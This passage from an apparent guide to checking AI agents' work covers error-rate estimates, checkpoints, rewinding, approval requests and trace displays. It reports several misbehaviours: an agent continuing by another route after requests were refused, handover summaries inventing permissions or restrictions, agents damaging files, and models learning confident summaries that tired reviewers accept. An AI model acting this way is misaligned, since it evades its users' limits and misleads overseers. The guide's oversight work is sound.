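If a reviewer has checked 400 unit conversions and corrected ten, the observed error rate is 2.5%. She will have missed some errors, so she should divide this rate by the share of errors she catches, which she can estimate from her performance on planted errors. If she catches 80%, the estimated error rate rises to 3.1%.

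Twenty checked conversions with no errors do not show that p is zero. A simple adjustment is to add one to the number of errors and two to the number of checks, which gives 1/22, or 4.5%. To see how high p could plausibly be, she can solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the error rate at which n checks would all be clean only 5% of the time. For 20 checks the answer is 14%, and for 300 it is 1%. The real limits are somewhat higher, because this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that she would notice any she came across.

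The choice of items can also distort the log. If the reviewer checks only figures that look suspicious, the error rate she records will be too high for ordinary figures, and she will learn nothing about the kinds of item she always skips. Checking a few skipped items at random solves this. A department that produces two hundred memos a month could check one minor date in every tenth memo, which would take two hours a month and provide 240 checks a year.

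She should keep separate estimates for different kinds of item, because an agent's ability is uneven across tasks and its record on dates is weak evidence of its accuracy on units. When the company changes its model or the software around it, she should treat the old estimates as a starting guess. She should also log the agent's stated confidence, but it should affect p only if the items the agent marked as doubtful have turned out to be wrong more often than the rest.

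### Whether to use the model at all

Sometimes so much needs checking that it would be quicker for a person to do the work. OpenAI's 2025 paper on GDPval, a benchmark made up of tasks from professional work, has a formula for this comparison. Let M be the time the model takes, R the time a person spends reviewing its output, H the time a person would need to do the whole task, and w the share of outputs the reviewer accepts. If a person redoes every rejected task from scratch, the expected time per task is

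M + R + (1 − w) × H.

Using the model saves time when the expected time is less than H, which happens when w is greater than (M + R)/H. Suppose an analyst would need 24 hours (H) to write the electricity memo, the agent takes one hour (M), and a thorough review takes five (R). The break-even point is 6/24, so the agent saves time if the reviewer accepts more than a quarter of its memos. If she accepts 60%, the expected time is 1 + 5 + 0.4 × 24 = 15.6 hours. If the analyst can do other work while the agent runs, M is close to zero and the break-even point falls to about 21%.

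Review time affects the break-even point much more than the agent's speed does. Cutting the agent's time from an hour to six minutes would lower the break-even point only from 25% to 21%, but doubling review time from five hours to ten would raise it to 46%.

Few figures for w have been published. The closest come from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes as a test on real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of AI work that is at least as good. Human Progress' repost of the announcement, under the same title, gives scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first came out.

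If w is 16%, the memo would take an expected 26.2 hours, slightly longer than doing it by hand. But the index is a poor match for the memo, because its projects include architecture, animation and audio as well as data analysis, and newer models have come out since. A company would get a better estimate from its own acceptance rate for the kind of report it needs.

The formula understates the time saved in one respect, because reviewers can often repair a rejected output. In Epoch's October test, w was zero on a strict reading, because staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. But if repairing a memo took half as long as writing one, the expected time would be 1 + 5 + 12 = 18 hours, and the agent would still save six hours even if none of its first drafts were acceptable. Asking the agent to try again takes another M + R, and is worthwhile if the second attempt has more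 than a 25% chance of success. That chance may be well below w, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

In another respect the formula is too generous, because it assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad output. Suppose she catches only a share c of the bad memos, and each one she misses costs L hours. The expected time becomes

M + R + (1 − w) × (c × H + (1 − c) × L).

The table uses the same memo and a catch rate of 80%.

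| Share of memos that are good enough | Expected hours if she catches every bad memo | If she misses one in five, at a cost of 40 hours | If she misses one in five, at a cost of 400 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 26.2 | 28.8 | 89.3 |
| 25% | 24.0 | 26.4 | 80.4 |
| 60% | 15.6 | 16.9 | 45.7 |
| 90% | 8.4 | 8.7 | 15.9 |

A missed error that wastes 40 hours hardly changes the decision. If it wastes 400 hours, an agent that is right 60% of the time goes from saving about eight hours to losing almost 22. In this version, w is the share of memos that really are good enough. The share the reviewer accepts would be higher because it includes the bad memos she missed, so a company that puts its acceptance rate into the original formula will overestimate the model if its reviewer is careless.

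The 24-hour figure for doing the work by hand also leaves out human error, and a fair comparison needs an error rate for both the analyst and the agent. If one in ten of the analyst's own memos were wrong and nobody noticed, and each one added 400 hours, her expected time would be 64 hours, and the agent would be the better choice at 60% after all.

The same calculation can apply to part of a job. Suppose four of the filings show electricity use only in a scanned bar chart, the kind of material models misread most often. To check the agent's figure, the reviewer has to read the chart herself, so R is as large as H and no value of w makes the agent worth using for that step. She might as well read the four charts first and give the agent the numbers.

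## Choosing when to stop the agent and check

The reviewer could find the mistake at step 12 by opening the filing with the 900 terajoules. If she opens it only after the agent has finished, the mistake has already reached the regional totals, the charts, the recommendation and the summary, and the agent has to redo them all. Checkpoints, planned points at which work stops until someone has checked it, can prevent this. The electricity memo has five natural checkpoints.

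| Checkpoint | A mistake it catches | Steps to redo if she finds it there | Steps to redo if she finds it in the finished memo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plan, before step 1 | The agent intends to use filings for 2023, not 2025 | None | 20 |
| The assembled data, after step 12 | One figure is still in terajoules (step 8) | 5 | 13 |
| The first full result, after step 15 | The method for the six missing figures is unsuitable (step 13) | 3 | 8 |
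| Any action that nobody can undo | An email tells a landowner about the planned site | None | Redoing steps does not help |
| The finished text, after step 20 | The memo promises spare grid capacity without a source (step 18) | 3 | 3 |

The plan takes a few minutes to read, and a mistake in it can affect every later step. The plan should state the reporting year, the definition of a region, the common unit, how the agent will treat companies that report nothing, and what the finished table will contain. An Anthropic engineer describes a similar practice for building software with agents. Before each stage, one agent proposed what it would build and how to test it, and work began only when a second agent agreed. One stage had 27 test criteria. The engineer kept technical detail out of the overall plan because a wrong detail would spread into everything built on it.

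People also seem to read plans more critically than permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent shows them, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the users who rejected plans may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

The assembled table is the last place where each figure is listed with a single company. If the agent has kept the original figure, its unit and the page number, the reviewer can see "900 TJ" next to "900 GWh" and know that they can't both be right. She can also count the rows and look for zeros that may stand for unreadable scans.

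After step 15, the head of strategy has a ranking but no argument based on it yet. She can see that one company makes up 44% of the northern total, and she can ask for the ranking to be redone with a different method for the missing figures. Both checks are quick while nothing else depends on the ranking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, because seeing the recommendation first tends to pull their judgement towards it. The head of strategy could write down which region she expects to lead before she opens the ranking.

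An agent needs to stop for a check before any action that can't be undone, wherever it comes in the task. If the agent has emailed a northern landowner about a plot, correcting the memo won't undo the email. Such actions seem to be rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible. At that rate, only about one 20-step memo in six would include one, so stopping each time would add few interruptions. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, so the rate for analysis could be different.

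The finished text still needs to be checked, because the agent can add unsupported claims or leave out caveats while writing. If the earlier checks were sound, the reviewer can compare the text with the checked table instead of with 40 filings.

*Sherlock* (2025) arrives at a similar list with its rule for placing automatic checks on a limited budget. The rule always checks the final step, then the first steps, then the steps that combine the most inputs. In the memo, the combining steps would be merging the tables and adding up the regions. The rule is based on where errors occurred in the paper's own benchmarks, so it offers only mild support for the list here.

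### The arithmetic of spacing

Whether four checks catch more errors than one depends on what else changes along with the number of checks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, 18.2% of 20-step memos contain at least one mistake. Suppose a single check at the end catches 60% of the flawed memos, and the agent fully repairs every memo the check catches. Then 7.3% of all memos (0.182 × 0.4) are still flawed.

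Now suppose the reviewer checks after every five steps and looks only at those five. The chance of a mistake in one five-step piece is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. If the reviewer again catches 60% of mistakes, 1.96% of pieces remain flawed after the check. The chance that all four pieces are correct is (1 − 0.0196)^4, or 92.4%, which leaves 7.6% of memos flawed.

| When she checks | Memos still flawed at a 60% catch rate | Memos still flawed at an 80% catch rate |
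| --- | --- | --- |
| Once, after step 20 | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| After every five steps | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| After every step | 7.7% | 3.9% |

Spacing out the checks therefore gains nothing by itself. The single check does slightly better because the calculation assumes that catching a flawed memo fixes every mistake in it.

Checking more often helps only if the reviewer catches a larger share of the flawed work. If she catches 60% of flawed memos when she checks all 20 steps at once, but 80% of flawed pieces when she checks five steps at a time, the share of memos that remain flawed falls from 7.3% to 3.9%. A higher catch rate is plausible because she has less to keep in mind with a short piece and can still see the original units. But frequent checks can also make her careless. If she tired of the interruptions and her catch rate dropped to 50%, 9.4% of memos would be flawed, more than with a single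 check at the end.

Early checks also reduce the work to redo. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise real agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both a single check at the end and several checks along the way. A program scheduled the checks along the way to minimise the expected time.

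Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time than a check of the whole run, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. Zhou and colleagues put a mistake in six of each person's seven trials, so the saving would be smaller with an agent that is usually right. They didn't measure the share of mistakes people caught, so the 80% above remains an assumption.

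A third benefit is that the agent does not read its own mistakes. If the reviewer corrects the 900 at step 12, the agent won't look for reasons why northern demand is so high. This can also limit self-conditioning, and less self-conditioning may be one reason the sliding window helped in the running-sum experiment. The table above leaves this benefit out. Extra mistakes in an already flawed memo would not change the share of flawed memos, but they would make that memo worse and slower to repair.

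### How far apart to put the checks

There is a formula for the best spacing. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider an agent that goes back to the last checkpoint whenever a check fails. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step and c the cost of a check, measured in steps. When c and ε are small, the cheapest number of steps between checks is approximately

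√(c/ε).

If a check takes as much work as one step and the agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps, the agent should stop for a check about every ten steps. It should stop more often if mistakes are more common and less often if checks take more work.

The researchers tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each using the result of the one before. The model made a mistake in about 4.9% of steps, and a check took 0.87 times as much work as a step, so the rule gave a check every four steps. With these checks, only one of 100 new chains failed, whereas about half of a separate set had failed without checks. The total work with checks matched the researchers' prediction.

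The formula assumes that a check never misses a mistake and takes the same amount of work however many steps it covers. A computer program did the checking in this test. Zhao and colleagues show that checking every step is best if the work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Comparing 40 figures with their filings takes a reviewer the same time whether she does it in one sitting or four, but she also needs time at each stop to remember where she was. Only this fixed time per stop is a reason to space the checks out. Suppose, as before, that a full review takes five hours and the agent's work takes one, which comes to 18 minutes per step. If each stop adds ten minutes, c is 10/18, or 0.56, and the best spacing is about seven steps. This suggests roughly three stops for the memo, preferably at the end of a stage, since a half-merged table is hard to check.

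### Saved versions and returning to an earlier state

At each checkpoint the reviewer should save the table, the text and any code, with a note of what she checked, so that she can compare later versions with them. Otherwise she has to recheck everything or trust that the agent changed only what she asked for, which is risky given the sudden large failures in the DELEGATE-52 tests.

A save is most useful just after work that would take a long time to redo. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, the first step made up about three quarters of the work. A save point after it protected 157 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds when the run failed. An additional save point protected 42 seconds of work and saved no time. *RippleCP* presents these results as two observations, not a controlled test. Saving a table takes very little effort, so the reviewer can do it at every checkpoint. If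 she keeps only one version, it should be the checked table after step 12.

A reviewer who finds a mistake has to decide how far back to go. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) describes this choice for work with three stages: data, analysis and recommendation. Rerunning only the recommendation may leave an error in the data, while starting again throws away good work. An expert can therefore help by finding where the error began, even if the agent repairs it. In a simulation based on 177 real software defects, a policy for deciding when to ask an expert raised on-time completion by 3.3 percentage points over automatic recovery. The gain in overall value after costs was 1.85%, but this estimate was uncertain.

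*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work by itself. The system saves the agent's context and files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses one of these saved points and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files from that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

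The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it could only carry on from where it was, and 87.8% when it could rewind. They also continued each of 50 stuck runs both ways. Rewinding rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for carrying on.

| What the agent gets back | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier files, earlier context and the note | 87.8% |
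| Earlier files and the note, but not the earlier context | 65.9% |
| Earlier files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Earlier context and the note, but not the earlier files | 43.9% |
| Nothing (it can only carry on) | 62.2% |

An agent that returned to an earlier point in its context but kept the changed files did worse than one that never went back. The same could happen with the memo if the analyst tells the agent to return to step 8 but leaves the merged table and charts in its folder, because the agent may find the old totals there and use them.

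In one task, the agent had to repair a program library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged test cases that had to stay damaged. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite them with valid images. One agent carried on and made new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. Another restarted 26 times, which brought the files back but lost the finished repairs, and it never met all the requirements. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, changed the setting and completed the task.

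The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark the team had not built. Success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting from scratch with notes from earlier attempts lowered it to 70.8%. AgentRewind restores only the agent's own files and context, so it could not recall the email to the landowner. In the main tests, the agent also received software feedback identifying which requirement it had failed. The memo's agent has no such feedback to show that 900 is wrong, so someone has to find the mistake before rewinding can help.

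### Restarting in a fresh context

The reviewer can also close the session and open a new one. Unlike a compacted session, the new one contains only material she has checked. The Anthropic engineer found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs too early as its context filled, and that fresh starts fixed this but compaction didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the problem, so the engineer stopped using fresh starts. A company may therefore no longer need them to keep an agent working.

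Starting a new session helps get rid of mistakes. After correcting the 900 to 250, the reviewer can give the new session the original request, the checked table, a list of the six companies with no reported figures, and instructions for the remaining steps. The old session still contains the wrong figure and everything the agent based on it. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) explains that clearing the history helps when old material keeps the agent from a better approach, but also removes evidence the agent may need later. For example, if the agent had noted that one company has since sold a factory, the reviewer has to include that note in the new session.

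An agent that writes this handover itself can misstate what it is allowed to do. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested summaries written by two small open models. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that nobody had imposed, and between 0.1% and 1.3% included a false permission. In one case a man approved renaming something and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the summary recorded only the approval. The next session went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced false permissions with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

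These rates are low and come from weak models, but one false sentence in a handover note can misdirect the whole next session. "The analyst has confirmed the northern figures" would be damaging if she had confirmed only half of them. The note is short, so she can compare every line with her own record of what she checked.

### Approval requests

Many agents also ask for permission as they work, for instance before running a program or changing a file. People supervise poorly this way when there are many requests. In a study described in its article on auto mode, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding job and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

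The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check that replaces most approval requests, which it made the default on several plans in August 2026. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where those given ordinary approval requests approved 96 of the agent's 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. The catch rate depends on the set-up, but neither result justifies relying on approvals alone.

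*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the problem grows with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who spends the day approving an agent's actions gets less practice at the work itself, and so gets worse at recognising a bad action. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, in which developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train models on them, and the models learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

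This position paper relies on other people's studies and doesn't measure the feedback loop. The drop from 17% to 5% fits the claim about fatigue within a session, but it can't show whether people lose skill over months.

Asking less often can therefore be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who answers five requests with one who has reached her three-hundredth and approves it out of habit. Based on the tester study, a reviewer who has answered every request in a long session has about a 5% chance of stopping a dangerous action near the end. A reviewer who has answered only a few has about a 17% chance, if the agent asks about that action. By this rough estimate, asking less often is safer if the agent still asks about the dangerous action more than 29% of the time (5/17).

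A reviewer can't refuse an action that the agent never asks about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, users had too little information to decide because the request showed a command and not its effect. For example, an analyst asked to approve running "merge.py" learns almost nothing about what it will do. If the request instead reads "Merge 40 companies with the site table; 38 match and two will drop out", she has a reason to refuse.

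As users gain experience, they seem to approve fewer of an agent's actions and interrupt it more often. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a change in how people supervise, but the data don't show how many mistakes users missed. A programmer can often see a test fail while the agent works, but nothing on the screen would have changed when the agent entered 900 gigawatt-hours.

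Automatic approval checks would not have stopped that entry either. Anthropic designed its check to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and writing a wrong number in a table is none of these. For the memo, the analyst could let the agent read filings and edit its own tables without asking, have it stop at the planned checkpoints, and require approval for anything that leaves the company. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends a similar division, in which programs check whatever needs no judgement and people review finished pieces of work by comparing them with the previous version.

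When the analyst refuses a request, she should also say what the agent may do instead. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, but the agent continued by another route each time. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. If the analyst refuses to let the agent email the landowner, she should add that it may not contact anyone outside the company. Otherwise, it might contact the grid operator next.

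## Checking figures, sources, code and conclusions

Once the agent has stopped, the reviewer should write down what she expects before reading the agent's argument, so that it doesn't sway her. She should then work forwards from the filings to the recommendation, because a wrong input makes every later check less useful.

### Expectations and inputs

The expectation can be rough, but it needs numbers. Suppose the reviewer knows from the sales team that the largest customers are in the South and that the biggest of them uses about 300 gigawatt-hours a year. She writes down that the South will rank first, with 1,500 to 2,000 gigawatt-hours, and that no single company will be above 400. If the analysis then lists a company at 900, she has a reason to open that company's filing. If she had written only that the South would probably be high, almost any result would have fitted. Her estimate may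 be wrong, so a mismatch only shows her what to check.

Next she checks the table of extracted figures. The request covered 40 companies, so the table should have 40 rows, one per company, each with the right reporting year. The six companies that report no electricity use should have an estimate marked as such, not a zero. Every other figure should have its original unit and page number next to it. Sorting the column by size helps her find unit mistakes, which change a figure by a large factor and often push it to one end of the list.

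*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) identifies three unstated choices that cause replications of published results to fail: how to treat missing values, which cases to include, and how to transform variables. The memo involves all three, because the agent had to estimate six figures, decide whether to count a factory that closed mid-year, and convert the units. The reviewer should find the step where the agent made each choice.

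### Recalculating the headline figure

The agent's total for the North is 2,050 gigawatt-hours. If the reviewer reruns its program, she will get 2,050 again. She will also get 2,050 if she adds up the company figures in its table by hand, because the table already contains the mistake from step 8. To catch the mistake, she needs to check the total without using the agent's table.

Suppose nine companies report electricity use in the North. At four minutes per filing, the reviewer can copy their figures in the original units in 36 minutes. She can then convert the figures herself and add the agent's estimates for companies that report nothing, which gives a total of 1,400.

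Energy costs provide a quicker but rougher check. If the company with the 900 entry spent €27 million on electricity, and industrial users pay about €100 per megawatt-hour, it bought roughly 270 gigawatt-hours. This can't confirm the true figure of 250, but it makes 900 very unlikely, since that much electricity would have cost about €90 million.

She should then compare the totals with a figure from outside the analysis. Suppose the national statistics office publishes total industrial electricity use by region. The companies in the memo are only part of each region's industry, so their total for a region can't be higher than the office's figure.

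| Region | Total in the analysis (GWh) | Official total for all industry (GWh) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North, as the agent reported it | 2,050 | 1,650 | 124% |
| North, corrected | 1,400 | 1,650 | 85% |
| South | 1,800 | 2,200 | 82% |

The official figure may cover a different year or leave out electricity that factories generate themselves, so she should look up its definition and decide how large a gap she will accept before comparing the figures. The comparison also misses small errors. An extra 100 gigawatt-hours in the North would raise the share from 85% to 91%, which looks normal.

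### A unit error that passes every code test

Now suppose the agent had converted the terajoules correctly but misread another unit. Three small companies in the North print their electricity tables across two pages, with "MWh" only in the heading on the first page. The agent reads the second page and records 140, 170 and 190 gigawatt-hours, because most of the other filings use that unit. A gigawatt-hour is 1,000 megawatt-hours, so the agent has recorded 500 gigawatt-hours for three companies that used half a gigawatt-hour between them. The North's total rises from 1,400 to about 1,900 gigawatt-hours, and the memo again recommends the wrong region.

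| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The program runs without an error message | Passes |
| The table has 40 companies and no duplicates | Passes |
| Every figure has a unit | Passes |
| The code converts 250,000 megawatt-hours to 250 gigawatt-hours | Passes |
| No figure is negative or above 500 gigawatt-hours | Passes |
| The regional totals add up to the overall total | Passes |
| The North's total is below the official total for its industry | Fails, at 1,900 against 1,650 |

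Reading the code line by line wouldn't help either, because the code has no faults. It received three figures labelled "GWh" and correctly left them unchanged.

Testing the code is still worthwhile because it catches other mistakes. The reviewer can run the program on three made-up rows of 900 terajoules, 250,000 megawatt-hours and 250 gigawatt-hours, which should all come out as 250. If the program has no rule for terajoules, the first row will come out as 900.

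The failed comparison shows that the North's total is too high, but not which figure is wrong. She can find that figure by comparing each company's electricity use with its sales. At €100 per megawatt-hour, 170 gigawatt-hours would cost €17 million, which a company with sales of €6 million could not have paid. After opening that company's filing and seeing the two-page table, she can look for the same layout in the other filings.

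The official total is less useful for catching a figure that is too low. If the agent had entered a 250 gigawatt-hour company as 0.25, the North's total would have fallen to 1,150, or 70% of the official figure. That is low compared with the South's 82%, but still possible.

### Sources, assumptions and omissions

For each claim that supports the recommendation, the reviewer should open the source and read the passage, because a real source may not support the claim. One of the works cited in Deloitte's report was real, but an academic complained that its argument did not fit how Deloitte used it.

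In the memo, the claim that the North has ample spare grid capacity has no source in the trace. Suppose the reviewer asks for one, and the agent cites a filing where a company expects a new grid connection in 2029. The passage is real, but it supports a much weaker claim about one company's plans. She should cut the sentence or rewrite it to match the passage. She should also read the footnotes around any figure she checks, since a note such as "excludes leased sites" can change what the figure means.

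She then varies the main assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. Suppose the agent's estimates for the six companies add 60 gigawatt-hours to the North and 300 to the South, and that one large site is close to the boundary between the two regions.

| Change | North (GWh) | South (GWh) | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (corrected figures) | 1,400 | 1,800 | South by 400 |
| Halve all the estimates | 1,370 | 1,650 | South by 280 |
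| Double all the estimates | 1,460 | 2,100 | South by 640 |
| Double the northern estimates and remove the southern ones | 1,460 | 1,500 | South by 40 |
| Count the 210 GWh site near the boundary as northern | 1,610 | 1,590 | North by 20 |

Even an extreme change to the estimates, which looked like the weakest part of the analysis, leaves the South ahead. The boundary matters more because moving a site takes its electricity from one region and adds it to the other, so moving any site above 200 gigawatt-hours can overturn a lead of 400. If the agent chose the boundary at step 10 without mentioning it, the reviewer should add it to the memo and ask the head of strategy which definition she wants.

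Her last task is to look for what is missing. She compares the memo with the original request and the list of 40 companies, then considers what an opponent of the recommendation would bring up, such as the price of land or a large customer's plan to close a factory. She can also check the trace for pages that failed to load and searches that returned nothing, because the agent may have looked for something important, failed to find it and carried on.

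### Checking many figures by sample

Suppose the agent took ten figures from each filing, such as electricity use, energy costs and number of sites, for 400 in all. The reviewer checks 30 at random against the filings and finds no errors. The error rate could still be almost 10%, because the formula used for the log of corrections, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, gives p = 9.5% when n is 30. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives nearly the same answer (3/30, or 10%).

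Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean checks if the set of figures is very large. In a set of 400, she needs only 211 clean checks to rule out an error rate of 1% or more, because they cover over half the set.

If one of the 30 figures is wrong, the limit rises to 15%, and if two are wrong, it rises to about 20%. Finding out why a figure is wrong is usually more useful than recalculating the rate. If the cause is a table that runs over two pages, she should check every filing with such a table.

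Sampling works badly for rare, large errors. If the 900 is the only wrong figure among the 400, the error rate is only 0.25%, but the memo still recommends the wrong region. A random sample of 30 figures has a 7.5% chance of including the wrong one, and even a sample of 300 would miss it a quarter of the time.

The reviewer should therefore check all the largest electricity figures and sample the rest. Auditors have a related method, monetary unit sampling, which gives each item a chance of selection in proportion to its size. If she picks one of the North's 2,050 gigawatt-hours at random and checks the company it belongs to, she has a 44% chance of selecting the 900 gigawatt-hour figure. With five such picks, the chance of selecting it at least once is 94%. The method's weakness is that it rarely selects a figure that is far too small.

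Samples can also mislead when errors come in groups. If the agent opened the previous year's filing for one company, all ten of that company's figures may be wrong. Suppose the reviewer saves time by checking every figure in three randomly chosen filings and finds no errors. She has made 30 checks, but as many as 24 of the 40 filings could still be from the wrong year. If she instead checks one figure in each of 30 randomly chosen filings, and each check would reveal a wrong year, that number falls to two.

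### What reviewers gain from a trace

The trace contains the evidence for many of these checks, but people find it hard to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies in which people looked for an agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

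In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Most participants found the agent's trace wordy and repetitive.

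The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another, called Citation, was a short explanation with links to screenshots. The third, called Specification, listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts overall | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
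| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8 min 45 s |

Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which drew the most attention to the process, had the worst results.

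In the final study, the researchers added the lists of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
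| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. People caught errors somewhat faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that they were right. With 12 participants, these differences are uncertain. The range for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero, and the ranges for accuracy and speed include zero.

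The ticks beside the requirements may explain the added confidence. The researchers filled in the list from the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have evened out the results. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

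A reviewer can avoid some of this by starting from a number she wants to check, finding the step in the trace that produced it, and opening the filing that the step used. If she instead reads the trace from the beginning and asks whether the process makes sense, she will probably approve it, because converting every figure to gigawatt-hours is what the agent should have done. She should also write her own list of requirements from the original request. The agent's list of assumptions is still useful because it may include a choice, such as the regional boundary, that she hadn't thought of.

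### Finding errors with and without AI help

Reviewers increasingly have AI assistants themselves. The largest experiment on this, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, find errors in its code or data, and propose two extra tests of its conclusions. Some studies contained coding errors the organisers already knew about, such as badly merged datasets and wrongly defined variables.

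Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, the code or the data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the published results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
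| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good extra tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could in principle affect the study's result. The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The differences in the number of minor errors found could easily be due to chance.

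The results also show that a study can contain major errors even when its code reruns successfully. Reproducing a result meant running the original code and getting the published numbers. Nearly all the human-only teams did this, and they also found an average of 1.7 major errors in the studies they were reproducing.

It isn't clear why the assisted teams missed more errors. They may have left part of the responsibility to ChatGPT, as Brodeur and colleagues suggest, but the assisted teams that used it least did not find more errors than the heavier users. They may have found fewer, though the groups were too small to be sure. In later discussion groups, members of assisted teams said AI had sped up their work, but they were not measurably faster than the human-only teams.

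The experiment ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is weak evidence about current agents. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026) reports the opposite result. However, reproducing a finding is a different skill from noticing that it is wrong, and the gap in major errors was between two groups of people who could both reproduce the results. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, but it had only 20 runs per condition and treats its findings on how the conditions interact as exploratory.

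The AI-led teams judged a study without looking at it, relying on what a model told them, and found about one major error for every seven that the human-only teams found. A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary is in much the same position, even if the agent is far better than the model those teams used.

### Why the agent's own summary is not evidence

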